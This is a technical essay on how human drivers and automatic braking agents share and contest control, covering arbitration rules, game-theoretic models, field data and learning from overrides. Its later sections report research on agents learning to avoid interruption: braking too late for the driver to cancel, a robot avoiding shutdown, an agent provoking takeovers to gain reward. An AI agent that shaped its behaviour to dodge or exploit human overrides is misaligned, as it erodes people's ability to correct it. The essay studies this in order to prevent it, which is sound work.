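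The agent's own braking can also be more dangerous when it fails to detect a vehicle. Suppose a car is crossing a junction at 30 km/h and needs another 5 m to get clear of a vehicle turning towards it. At a steady speed, it is clear in 0.6 seconds. If the agent has not detected the turning vehicle and brakes at 8 m/s² for something further ahead, the car stops after 4.3 m, still in that vehicle's path. A driver who presses the accelerator here is trying to get out of the way. Wrongly overruling this driver results in a side-on collision, rather than the few units of inconvenience in the earlier example.

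An agent should therefore need a higher p to overrule the driver at a junction than on a straight road with nothing nearby. Before overruling, it could also check whether braking leads to a safe position, much as the reachability-aware agent described earlier checks whether it is still possible to escape by steering. That check depends on how well the agent detects other vehicles, which AAA found to be a weakness.

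### Consent, liability and unforeseen situations

Someone who buys a car may never have agreed to let it disregard the pedals. This objection is stronger when the system is compulsory, since buyers in Japan will eventually be unable to choose a new automatic without one. It is weaker for pedal error, when the driver presses the accelerator but wants the car to stop. An agent that holds the car back is then doing what the driver wants, and most people would presumably agree to that in advance if asked.

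The reply does not apply to the driver who meant to accelerate. That driver may be overruled so that the system can protect other drivers from their own mistakes, much as careful drivers have to accept speed limits. People outside the car matter too, because a pedestrian in front of it never consented to the risk of a pedal error. A driver who used an off switch would be accepting that risk for pedestrians as well. Consent is therefore a better reason to tell drivers clearly when the car may overrule them than to give them a general right to refuse.

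Drivers may also object to being liable for what the car did against their will. Making the carmaker liable while the agent is overruling the driver would address this, but would give the carmaker a reason to set the threshold too high. Suppose the carmaker pays the full 5 units when the agent overrules a driver needlessly, and nothing when a driver cancels the braking and hits a real obstacle. For the carmaker, C_m is then 0 and the threshold is 100 percent, so the agent should never overrule anyone. If the carmaker had to pay a fifth of the cost of a missed danger, its threshold would be 5/25, or 20 percent, which is still four times the threshold that minimises total harm.

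A law could correct this by making carmakers liable for both kinds of mistake. A technical rule such as Regulation 175 instead requires the car to limit acceleration in defined situations, regardless of the carmaker's own costs. Its narrow scope helps because regulators can define a full press of the accelerator a metre from a wall much more easily than a threshold for p on the open road.

The hardest objection to answer is that overruling the driver could be fatal in situations nobody planned for. A driver may need to push through a barrier, get away from an attacker or drive through smoke that the sensors register as a wall. Designers estimate p from ordinary driving, where such cases are too rare to affect the estimate.

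Cases in which the driver has to escape can matter even if they are rare. In the example with ten false activations, letting the agent prevail causes 50 units of harm per million kilometres, and letting the driver prevail causes 100. Suppose that overruling a driver who has to escape causes 1,000 units. If this happens once in 100 million kilometres, the harm from letting the agent prevail rises to 60 units per million, and the agent should still prevail. If it happens once in 10 million, the harm rises to 150, and the driver should prevail instead. Nobody appears to have measured the real rate.

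Designers can reduce this harm without knowing the rate by making overruling temporary or partial. If a second press restores the driver's authority, the car only briefly delays a driver who has to break through a barrier. A car that limits its speed instead of stopping lets the driver get away slowly. Neither measure would help a driver with less than a second to get out of a lorry's way.

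## How driver and agent come to act against each other

Rules about who prevails apply only when the driver and the agent are in conflict, meaning that each one's action makes the other's aim harder to reach. The agent's aim is whatever its rule or reward favours. For example, a driver may accelerate into a gap in traffic while the agent brakes to stay behind it. The two can also be in conflict when they share an aim but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Different demands do not always create a conflict. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s² for a real obstacle and the agent demands 8 m/s², both are trying to stop the car, and the extra braking helps the driver.

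### Swerving, waiting and overcorrecting

Braking and steering share the grip of the tyres. On a road that allows 9.8 m/s² in any direction, a car that brakes at b m/s² can accelerate sideways at no more than

√(9.8² − b²)

Braking at 8 m/s² therefore leaves about 5.7 m/s² for steering. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 19 m from an obstacle, too close to stop, and has to move 2 m sideways to clear it. If the driver can use all the grip for steering, the car needs 17.7 m and gets past. If the agent brakes at 8 m/s² during the swerve, the car needs 20.5 m and hits the edge of the obstacle at 78 km/h. The swerve also takes grip that the agent needs for braking.

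Gentler braking would avoid most of this conflict. At 5 m/s², the tyres can still provide 8.4 m/s² for steering, and the car clears the obstacle in 18.0 m. An agent that detects a swerve could therefore reduce braking rather than release the brakes completely.

Sometimes nobody brakes because each side leaves it to the other. The driver expects the agent to react, while the agent holds back because a touch on the pedal or wheel suggests that the driver is dealing with the danger. This is a failure to coordinate rather than a conflict, but it can cancel out the benefit of having an agent. Suppose a driver fails to brake for 1 hazard in 1,000 and the agent catches 90 percent of those. Then neither brakes for 1 hazard in 10,000. If the driver comes to rely on the agent and leaves 1 hazard in 100 to it, and the agent still catches 90 percent, neither brakes for 1 in 1,000, as many as with no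 agent.

Delays can make the car surge even when the driver and the agent are aiming for the same deceleration. Suppose both aim for 3 m/s², the car adds their demands together, and once a second each corrects its own demand by the whole error. At first each adds 3, so the car brakes at 6 m/s². A second later each takes 3 away, the braking stops, and the cycle repeats. If each side corrects a fraction g of the error, each step multiplies the error by (1 − 2g). When only one side corrects, the factor is (1 − g), so the full correction (g = 1) that causes surging in this example would remove the error in one step.

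If the driver and the agent have different targets, they can oppose each other more and more strongly without changing the car's motion. Suppose g is 0.5, the driver's target is 2 m/s² and the agent's is 5 m/s². After one correction the car brakes at 3.5 m/s², which matches neither target. Each second after that, the driver reduces their demand by 0.75 m/s² and the agent increases its demand by the same amount. By the third correction the driver is pressing the accelerator and the agent is demanding 4 m/s², but the car is still braking at 3.5 m/s².

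A startled driver may also cancel the agent's braking without meaning to. If the driver lifts off the brake by reflex and the software treats this as an override, the car does not brake until the driver presses the pedal again. At 50 km/h, half a second without braking takes the car 7 m closer to the obstacle.

Finally, the driver may be wrong about which system is active, as the driver in the Paris crash probably was when he mistook emergency braking for regenerative braking. A driver who has switched off adaptive cruise control by tapping the brake may still expect it to slow the car for the next queue, when only emergency braking remains automatic. In their review of shared decision-making, Wang and colleagues attribute failures of cooperation to wrong estimates of the driving situation or of the driver's intent, but the driver can also misjudge what the car is about to do.

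### Driver and controller as players in a game

Game theory describes what happens when two parties each choose their best action while allowing for what the other will do. Suppose that the brake command B is the sum of the driver's demand D and the agent's demand A. The driver wants to hold a steady speed, and the agent's target is a deceleration of 6 m/s². Each side has a cost that grows with the distance from its target and with its own effort:

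driver's cost = B² + 0.5 · D²

agent's cost = (B − 6)² + 0.5 · A²

The driver's cost is lowest when D = −A/1.5 for any given A, and the agent's is lowest when A = (6 − D)/1.5 for any given D. Both conditions hold only when D = −4.8 and A = 7.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice.

The driver and the agent could also each ignore the other. Alternatively, the driver could choose first, knowing how the agent will respond, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. Or both could minimise the sum of their costs, which is the cooperative solution.

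| How the two sides choose | Driver's demand | Agent's demand | Car's deceleration | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 28 |
| Nash equilibrium | −4.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 56 |
| Driver leads, agent follows | −2.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 35 |
| Cooperation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 20 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the driver presses the accelerator hard while the agent brakes hard, and the car slows only gently. Both are worse off than if they had ignored each other. Cooperation produces almost the same deceleration with very little effort.

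Na and Cole, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, simulated a steering conflict of this type. When an obstacle, such as a pedestrian running into the road, appears in front of a car travelling at 72 km/h, the controller steers left and the driver steers right. Each has a penalty for straying from its chosen path and for its own steering. As in the braking example, both steered harder in the Nash game than when each ignored the other, because each compensated for the other's steering.

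The driver and the agent had each chosen a path around the obstacle, one to the left and the other to the right. When both gave the same weight to their own path, the car went straight on. In the cooperative version neither steered, which removed the wasted effort, but the car still went straight on because a compromise between left and right leads to the obstacle. To resolve this conflict, one side has to give up its plan.

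Ko (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Decision Making for Self Driving & Shared Control*, found similar compromises. In Ko's simulation, the driver has not noticed a slower vehicle ahead and stays in lane, while the machine tries to change lanes. In three types of game, including the cooperative one, the car settled midway between the two paths. When the driver led and the machine followed, the car settled closer to the machine's path. The table shows the same pattern, because a driver who anticipates the agent's response pushes less hard against it.

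Ko also proposes a measure of conflict, which multiplies the machine's error in following its own path by its share of authority. The result is high when the machine has most of the authority and the car still does not go where the machine is steering it. In Ko's design, if the driver resists, the machine gives way when the risk of a collision is low and takes full control when it is high. If the measure were used for braking, the software could mistake an icy road for a resisting driver, because even an agent with full authority would miss its target deceleration on ice.

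There is some evidence that people respond to automation as these models predict. Na and Cole (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, fitted a Nash model and a conventional driver model to the steering of six people in a simulator. The Nash model fitted three of them significantly better, and the two models fitted the other three equally well. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, which also measured six drivers, found the Nash strategy better than the classic driver model. Three drivers out of six are too few to assume that a typical driver counteracts the automation, and none of the six was braking.

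Designers can also use a game-theoretic model to plan a handover. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) gradually change how much weight each side gives to staying on a common path. They estimated the weights from ten people's driving in a simulator, then simulated lane changes at 120 km/h. In a double lane change, sharing control equally during the handover reduced a combined measure of path error, instability and steering effort by 10.6 percent compared with an abrupt handover. An adaptive version, in which the automation's share starts at half and grows as the driver strays from the path, reduced the measure further.

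The adaptive version helps a struggling driver by giving the automation more authority, which works because both are meant to follow the same path. If the driver leaves that path on purpose, for example to avoid something the sensors have missed, the automation treats this as poor driving and takes more authority, which would make the conflict worse.

### What drivers do when automatic braking starts

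On the road, most automatic braking seems to add to braking the driver has already begun. Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025), in *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, analysed tens of thousands of interventions in Volvo and Renault trucks registered in France and Germany. These trucks show a red light, then add flashing and a sound, then may brake gently, and finally brake fully, at more than 5 m/s². In about three quarters of cases, the driver was already braking when the flashing began. Full braking occurred in only 5 percent of cases, and in 98 percent of those the driver was already braking when it began.

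Schindler and colleagues examined 117 warnings on motorway-type roads that came before the driver had braked. In 31 percent of these, the driver was pressing the accelerator before the warning and kept pressing it afterwards. In another 2.6 percent, the driver pressed it again towards the end of the warning, possibly to override the system. These drivers were working against the agent, at least briefly. The logs contain pedal positions but no video of the cab, so they cannot show whether a driver was distracted or had looked and decided that there was no need to brake.

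The researchers also examined 56 cases in which full braking began before the driver had braked. In nine of them, the driver never braked. The trucks had been travelling at around 75 km/h, an average of about 17 m behind the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles brake equally hard to a stop, a truck that close has to start braking within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it.

Schindler and colleagues suggest that such short gaps could mean drivers had come to rely on the system. But they selected these cases because the system had to brake, so we would expect short gaps anyway, and they had no comparison group of trucks without the system. An earlier field study that they cite gives some evidence against reliance, since truck drivers came within one second of the vehicle ahead in 15.9 percent of following events with a collision warning system and 16.3 percent without one.

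Car drivers may leave more of the braking to the agent than truck drivers do. Schindler and colleagues also cite an American study of 2,000 passenger cars, in which the driver was already slowing in 33 percent of interventions and did not brake at all in 48 percent. The two studies selected interventions differently, so the comparison is rough.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how people react when a machine acts on a danger they cannot see. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at a fixed 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. Two of the obstacles were invisible to the driver, and the automation failed to detect another two. The participants shared the steering with the automation in three ways. In one, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In another, it steered until the driver pressed a button. In the third,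 both turned the same wheel, and each could sense the other's force. The table shows how many obstacles the participants hit.

| Obstacle | Automation takes over | Driver takes over by button | Both turn the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by both | 3 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 1 of 198 |
| Invisible to the driver | 19 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Missed by the automation | 0 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

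The worst result came when the automation intervened to avoid an obstacle that the driver could not see. Many participants would not let go of the wheel, so they held the vehicle on course for it. The differences between the three kinds of sharing were statistically significant only in this case.

This result seems to contradict de Winter's calculation that trading control prevents more collisions in emergencies than sharing it. The difference is partly due to the hardware, because the motor had to turn a wheel that the driver was holding. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that steer-by-wire would behave very differently. Brakes are more like steer-by-wire, because a driver cannot physically stop them from engaging. A driver who sees no danger can still press the accelerator, and the arbitration rule then determines whether this resists the agent as gripping the wheel does.

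Sharing control also caused some collisions that neither side had when driving alone. Alone, the participants avoided all 264 obstacles that they could see, and the automation avoided all 24 that it could detect. Together they hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both had detected. At that rate, the participants driving alone would have hit about four of their 264.

Relying on the automation also delayed drivers' reactions. When the automation was steering and missed an obstacle, drivers began to move aside 8.3 m before the obstacle on average, compared with 11.6 m when both driver and automation had detected it. At this speed, the difference is a third of a second. The participants knew the automation would miss two obstacles in every run, so drivers who rarely see it fail might take longer to react.

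Drivers who find a system annoying may switch it off. For *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues checked 983 vehicles that owners had brought to American dealerships for servicing. Front crash prevention, which includes AEB, was on in 93 percent of the vehicles that had it, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51 percent. One likely reason is that lane systems act far more often in ordinary driving, when the driver sees no need for help. Drivers might also switch off a learned agent that made frequent small corrections to their braking, even if each correction was sensible.

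### Pedals and wheels that push back

Haptic controls let each side sense through touch what the other is trying to do. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' shared wheel, a motor turned the wheel towards the angle the automation had chosen, with more force the further the wheel was from that angle. Drivers could resist by tightening their grip and tensing their arms, or give way by relaxing.

An accelerator can work in the same way. Suppose that a motor pushes the pedal back towards the position the agent has chosen, like a spring of stiffness k_A, and the driver's foot holds it like a spring of stiffness k_D. The pedal then comes to rest at

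(k_A × agent's position + k_D × driver's position) / (k_A + k_D)

This is a weighted average, and the driver can change the weights by tensing a leg. If the motor is twice as stiff as a relaxed foot, the agent has two thirds of the authority. If the driver tenses until the foot is four times as stiff as when relaxed, the agent's share falls to one third. The driver doesn't need a button to change the shares, and feels the disagreement before the car has changed speed much.

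Resisting the agent takes physical effort. In this example, tensing the foot doubles the force on it, and the driver has to sustain that force for as long as the disagreement lasts. A soft motor makes the agent easier to resist but also easier to overlook. As with other soft protection, a driver who panics or has hit the wrong pedal would also gain authority by pressing harder.

The accelerator is a better place for this feedback than the brake pedal. If the accelerator pushes the foot up, the driver's natural response is to ease off, as the feedback intends. A brake pedal that pushed back harder to signal danger might make the driver press less. In a brake-by-wire car, the pedal feel simulator could instead let the pedal sink more easily, though this would change the feel that drivers use to judge a stop.

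In the steering experiment, haptic sharing had the fewest collisions, 6 in 330 obstacles, compared with 10 when drivers took over by button and 22 when the automation took over, but the differences across all obstacles were not statistically significant. The haptic wheel produced significantly tighter manoeuvres, with the vehicle straying 2.48 m from the centre line on average, compared with 2.63 m and 2.74 m.

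Drivers did worse with the haptic wheel when the automation had missed the obstacle, because they had to steer against a motor that was holding the vehicle on the centre line. The vehicle strayed 2.87 m in these cases, compared with 2.17 m when only the automation had detected the obstacle. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that their motor was too strong. Drivers in Petermeijer's track test nevertheless preferred a resisting wheel to trading control.

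A well-designed handover can reduce the driver's effort. In a simulated lane change by Shehmar and colleagues, based on one participant's driving, the driver's steering input ranged from −2.0 to +1.9 after an abrupt handover, but only from −0.9 to +0.9 after an adaptive one. The simulated driver was following the same path as the automation, so this result shows the reduction when the two agree. A haptic control cannot reduce effort as much for a driver who disagrees with the agent, because it signals the disagreement by making the driver work harder.

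### Disabling one side: the Tempe crash

A designer can also prevent conflict by switching one controller off. In Uber's test cars, both Uber's experimental automated driving system and Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking (AEB) could apply the brakes. In March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the braking arrangement in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

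Uber had set up the car so that Volvo's AEB was off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize between braking commands if both systems sent them. Disabling the AEB avoided both problems but also removed the only other machine that could have braked for the pedestrian.

To guard against false activations, Uber's system held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the danger. The delay also gave the human operator time to take over. The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 43 mph (69 km/h), but did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. The delay relied partly on an operator who had been looking at a phone and leaving the driving to the software.

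The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the danger, the impact speed would have been roughly 16 mph (25 km/h). Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its automatic emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three.

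A simpler solution to the braking conflict would have been for the car to follow the larger demand, because two controllers that can only add braking do not then obstruct each other. However, the car would also brake for the false detections of both, and Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid such braking. After the crash, Uber changed its system so that Volvo's AEB stayed on during automated driving.

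### Judging afterwards whether the braking was needed

To reduce conflicts, engineers need to know which interventions were justified, but the driver's reaction often makes this hard to determine. If the driver brakes just after the agent does and the car stops in time, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether there would have been a collision if neither had braked.

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, point out that researchers do not even agree on what makes an intervention necessary. Some ask whether the driver would have wanted it, some whether the situation was dangerous enough, and others whether a collision would otherwise have happened. Betschinske and Peters use the last of these. They reconstruct what would have happened with a driver who did not react:

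- The other road user moves exactly as in the recording.
- The car follows its recorded path, but from the moment of the prediction it keeps the acceleration it had then.
- If the two overlap at any time in the next few seconds, the predicted collision counts as true, and otherwise as false.

The test of the method used drone recordings of traffic covering nearly 60,000 km of driving. A simple AEB algorithm ran on the recordings and marked where it would have braked, but no car braked automatically. Excluding incomplete and faulty recordings left 204 events, of which the method classed 36 as true and 168 as false.

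Three people with a background in automotive engineering also labelled the events. All three agreed on whether the braking was justified in 73 percent of them. Two of the three gave ratings that were closer on average to the method's than to those of the other labellers. The labellers saw only outlines moving on a map, so they might have agreed more often if they had seen video from the car.

Labellers mainly disputed events in which a collision was easy to avoid. Of the 36 events that the method classed as true, 21 had at least one labeller who was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of these, a change in acceleration of well under 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision. For example, a driver who brakes at 3.5 m/s² from 50 km/h, 26 m from a stationary van, would hit it at 12 km/h, but would stop in time at 3.8 m/s². The method counts this as a real collision, although most drivers would brake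 slightly harder and avoid it.

Swerving causes the opposite error. The method treats the recorded path as the one the driver intended all along. If the driver swerves around a real obstacle, they therefore appear never to have been heading for it, and the method classes justified braking as false. Betschinske and Peters accept errors in this direction because overlooking a false activation is worse in a safety test than counting one too many.

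Other engineers use the driver's reaction as evidence of whether an intervention was false. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) studied 123 interventions in a fleet of 20 Volvo buses. They classed an intervention as false if the time to collision was above a threshold of at least 1.4 seconds, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. By this test, 63 of the interventions were false.

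The second condition conflicts with the purpose of AEB, which is meant to help drivers who are looking away and do not brake. Gong and Wang treat the lack of braking as a sign that there was no danger. In three of the activations they classed as false, there was a vehicle or other target ahead and the time to collision was only 1.05 to 1.48 seconds. Betschinske and Peters assume an inattentive driver from the start, so their method could class the same events as true.

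The driver's braking can also make a false activation look justified. In 60 of the 123 interventions, the bus's radar had no target ahead, and Gong and Wang counted 43 of these as true because the driver was braking. Some of those drivers may have seen a danger that the radar missed, but others may have been slowing for a bus stop or reacting to the bus's own braking.

The false activation rate therefore depends heavily on how engineers interpret the driver. The rate is 51 percent under Gong and Wang's rule, 34 percent without the rule's condition about the driver, and 86 percent if every intervention without a radar target counts as false.

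Gong and Wang also found that the driver was already braking in 93 percent of true activations and 29 percent of false ones, and that 23 of the 24 drivers who used the accelerator did so during false ones. These figures are weak evidence of whether drivers judge danger well, because the rule for classifying activations as true or false used the driver's braking, and drivers who were pressing the accelerator were not braking. Video was available for only one of the 123 events. A forward camera would settle many of the cases without a radar target, but it could not show what the driver would have done if the bus had not braked.

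## What an agent learns from being overridden

Engineers who misread a driver's reaction miscount false activations, but when an agent keeps learning from its own driving, the same misreading changes how the car brakes. An override affects what happens next and therefore the agent's reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to that reward, even if the driver did not mean to teach the agent anything.

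Suppose an agent can respond to a hazard by braking gently and early or by braking hard and late. The values below are invented. Gentle early braking is worth 0 if the driver leaves it alone, but half the time the driver cancels it and the outcome is worth −10, perhaps because the car ends up far too close to the vehicle ahead. Hard late braking is worth −3 because it is unpleasant and leaves little margin, but it comes too late for the driver to cancel. What the agent learns depends on which action the software stores with each outcome.

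| Action stored with the outcome | Value of early braking | Value of late braking | Value of releasing the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chose | −5 | −3 | No data |
| What the car carried out | 0 | −3 | −10 |

If the software stores the agent's choice, the agent's estimate for early braking moves toward the average of 0 and −10, and the agent switches to hard late braking. With a starting estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the switch takes about nine attempts on average. The agent would also switch at any other cancellation rate above 30 percent. If the software stores what the car did, the −10 counts against releasing the brakes, and the agent keeps braking early.

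With this driver, braking early earns the agent an average reward of −5, so it would collect more by braking late. But late braking leaves the driver unable to cancel, even though the arbitration rule is the same. A designer who wants drivers to keep the power to cancel has to accept an agent that does not maximise its reward while they use it.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) sets out conditions under which an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. In the paper's example, a robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot so learns to stay inside, even though its owner still cares more about the boxes outside.

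Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as part of the task. At each step, the probability that the agent takes action a is

θ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it must follow when interrupted, such as releasing the brakes. The variable I is 1 if the driver calls for an interruption and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys.

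The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for every pattern of interruptions and every π_INT, θ can be raised towards 1 in some way that still lets the policy become, in the long run, as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. The agent obeys, but learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. The off-switch game, by contrast, is about whether an agent should defer in a single decision.

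Q-learning can meet this condition because it values each step by the best action available at the next one. Suppose early braking takes two steps and the driver may cancel it between them. At the second step, continuing to brake is worth 0 and releasing the brakes is worth −10. Early braking is therefore worth 0 at the first step, however often the driver cancels it.

Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next. Half the time that action is releasing the brakes, so Sarsa assigns early braking a value of −5 and switches to late braking. Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of the behaviour that produced the data, which here includes the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced.

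Even Q-learning needs an accurate record of the action taken. If the log contains the agent's demand instead of the brake command, a driver's release of the brakes will be recorded as "continued braking", and Q-learning will attribute the −10 reward to braking. Some overrides also match none of the agent's actions. Chae and colleagues' agent can choose only among four braking levels, so it has no action that corresponds to a driver accelerating.

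Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily adapt policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. PPO, one of the algorithms in Wang and colleagues' three-vehicle study, is such a method. In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) used PPO to train an agent that shares control of a simulated tree-harvesting machine. They rewarded the agent for making progress on the task and for staying close to the operator's input. When the operator's action replaced the agent's with 80 percent probability, training was much harder and produced a worse policy than training without overrides.

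Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the designed reward conflicted with what the operator might have wanted. On-policy learning may also have contributed, but they did not compare PPO with an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning. Their overrides were also random, whereas drivers usually have a reason to override, so the result is only a warning about the possible effects of frequent overrides.

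The proof for Q-learning assumes conditions that a car on the road cannot meet. There must be a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal crashes. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often, including not braking for a pedestrian. And it has to ignore some interruptions at first, because if it always obeyed them, it might never find out what happens without them.

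Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, natural logarithms and ten steps a second, the agent would still ignore 7 percent of interruptions after 28 hours and 5 percent after three years of continuous driving. A smaller c would reduce these percentages but slow learning. A car that deliberately ignored some overrides would be unlikely to satisfy UN Regulation 152. The problem disappears if the agent finishes learning before anyone can interrupt it, because a fixed policy cannot adapt to interruptions.

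### Learning from another car's overrides

An agent can also learn from overrides in other vehicles. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses a little for following too closely. Adam, in the car in front, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, which stops Adam from slowing them both down. If Adam then sees snow ahead, he is afraid to brake, even though he can still override his car.

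Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions, not its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose instead that, given the current state, action and value estimates, how an agent updates those estimates must not depend on how often anyone interrupts. Q-learners meet this condition if each of them observes what all the others do and they explore enough.

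Q-learners that record only their own actions can learn misleading values for those actions when another agent is overridden. In a simple game, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. If someone keeps forcing one agent to choose 1, the other learns that 0 rarely earns a reward, although it would if its partner were free to choose.

El Mhamdi and colleagues keep interruptions from distorting what agents learn by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted and deleting those steps from the training data. On the road, a car would need to know when a person had braked the car in front, but brake lights do not show whether a person or the agent braked.

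Deleting steps can also bias what an agent learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that if every step leading to a particular state is deleted, the agent will conclude that it can never reach that state. Their proof avoids this by assuming that, given the state and the action, interruptions do not depend on the outcome. Drivers break that assumption whenever they see something the agent does not.

Suppose an agent brakes 100 times, 50 of them needlessly, and the driver cancels 40 of the needless cases and none of the others. If the software deletes the cancelled cases, 10 of the remaining 60 are needless, so the agent's false activation rate appears to be 17 percent instead of 50. If the software keeps the cancelled cases and stores them as "released the brakes", all 40 end without a collision, so releasing the brakes looks safe, though it was safe only because the driver chose when to do it.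 To learn correctly from these cases, the agent needs some information about what the driver saw, even if only how the driver pressed the pedal.

### Takeovers as lessons

An override can also be useful training data, because it suggests that the car was doing something wrong and shows what a person did instead. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a driving agent from takeovers without any reward from the simulator. A person watched it drive and took over with a steering wheel and pedals in risky situations. Training on these takeovers raised the estimated value of the person's actions and lowered that of the actions the agent had proposed. The agent also received a penalty at the first step of each takeover, so it would learn to need less help.

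| Training method | Steps of driving | Critical failures in training | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeovers | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning with a designed reward (SAC) | 1,000,000 | About 2,770 | 82% |
| Imitation of recorded human driving | 36,000 | None (no driving) | 1% |

The person drove for only 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, and training took about 50 minutes. The main experiment had three runs, each with one person. The agent still performed far worse than a human driver, who succeeded 98 percent of the time.

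The penalty for takeovers was hard to get right. Without it, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road, because this made the person take over and supply actions with high values. With a constant penalty for every takeover, the agent never moved from the starting point. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent both behaviours, though Li and colleagues ran each variant only once.

The constant penalty probably failed because people take over late. By the time a person reacts, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and the penalty then falls on the correction. Li and colleagues instead made the penalty depend on how far the two actions differed:

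penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's)

This penalty is 0 if the agent's and the person's actions point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. If nobody is steering, gentle and hard braking point the same way, so an agent that brakes far too weakly gets no penalty. In that case, only the value estimates can teach the agent to brake as hard as the person did.

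Penalising takeovers also makes hard late braking more attractive in the example at the start of this section, because the driver never has time to cancel it. Li and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were overcautious. They drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, because people had usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

More recent work starts with a policy that already drives fairly well. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains such a policy to imitate an expert's takeovers, then to prefer the expert's behaviour in those situations. *DTCCL* (2025), on automated buses, treats each takeover as a valuable example of how the policy differs from an expert. Both methods depend on the takeover having been correct.

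In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume that drivers sometimes take over too late or unnecessarily. They collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after. They then moved the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

A neural network scores these earlier corrections alongside the recorded driving and more than a hundred variations on the car's own plans. The highest-scoring path replaces the recorded one as a training example only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores clearly higher. This happened in about a third of cases. The driving model then learns to imitate the revised examples, so the method is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

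Ren and colleagues tested the result in 587 difficult situations reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model got through 70.9 percent of them without a collision or other failure. Direct imitation of the drivers raised this to 75.3 percent, and the revised examples raised it to 81.6 percent. When another vehicle cut in, direct imitation lowered the success rate from 86.9 to 84.9 percent, while the revised examples raised it to 92.7 percent.

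In one test, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original model braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit them, but the retrained one braked earlier, at up to 3.8 m/s², and avoided the collision. A driver might want this kind of early, moderate braking from a shared system. However, the other road users followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the car. Only 8 percent of the takeovers concerned braking, traffic signals or other minor categories, so the data contain few direct disagreements over the brakes.

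### What a takeover proves

A takeover does not prove that the agent was wrong. In the earlier example based on Li Auto's figures, only 23 percent of accelerator presses during automatic braking cancelled a false activation. An agent that treated every such press as a correction would mostly learn not to brake for real obstacles.

Even a driver who is right to object may respond badly. The braking in the Paris crash was probably a false activation, so an agent could learn from the override not to brake in that situation. It should not learn to hold the accelerator down for about 20 seconds, as the driver then did. The decision to override and the driving that follows are separate pieces of evidence, but direct imitation combines them.

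The absence of a takeover proves even less. Li and colleagues' method treats whatever the person allows as acceptable, which is reasonable when that person is paid to watch for an hour. A driver at home in traffic may not have intervened because they were looking at a phone.

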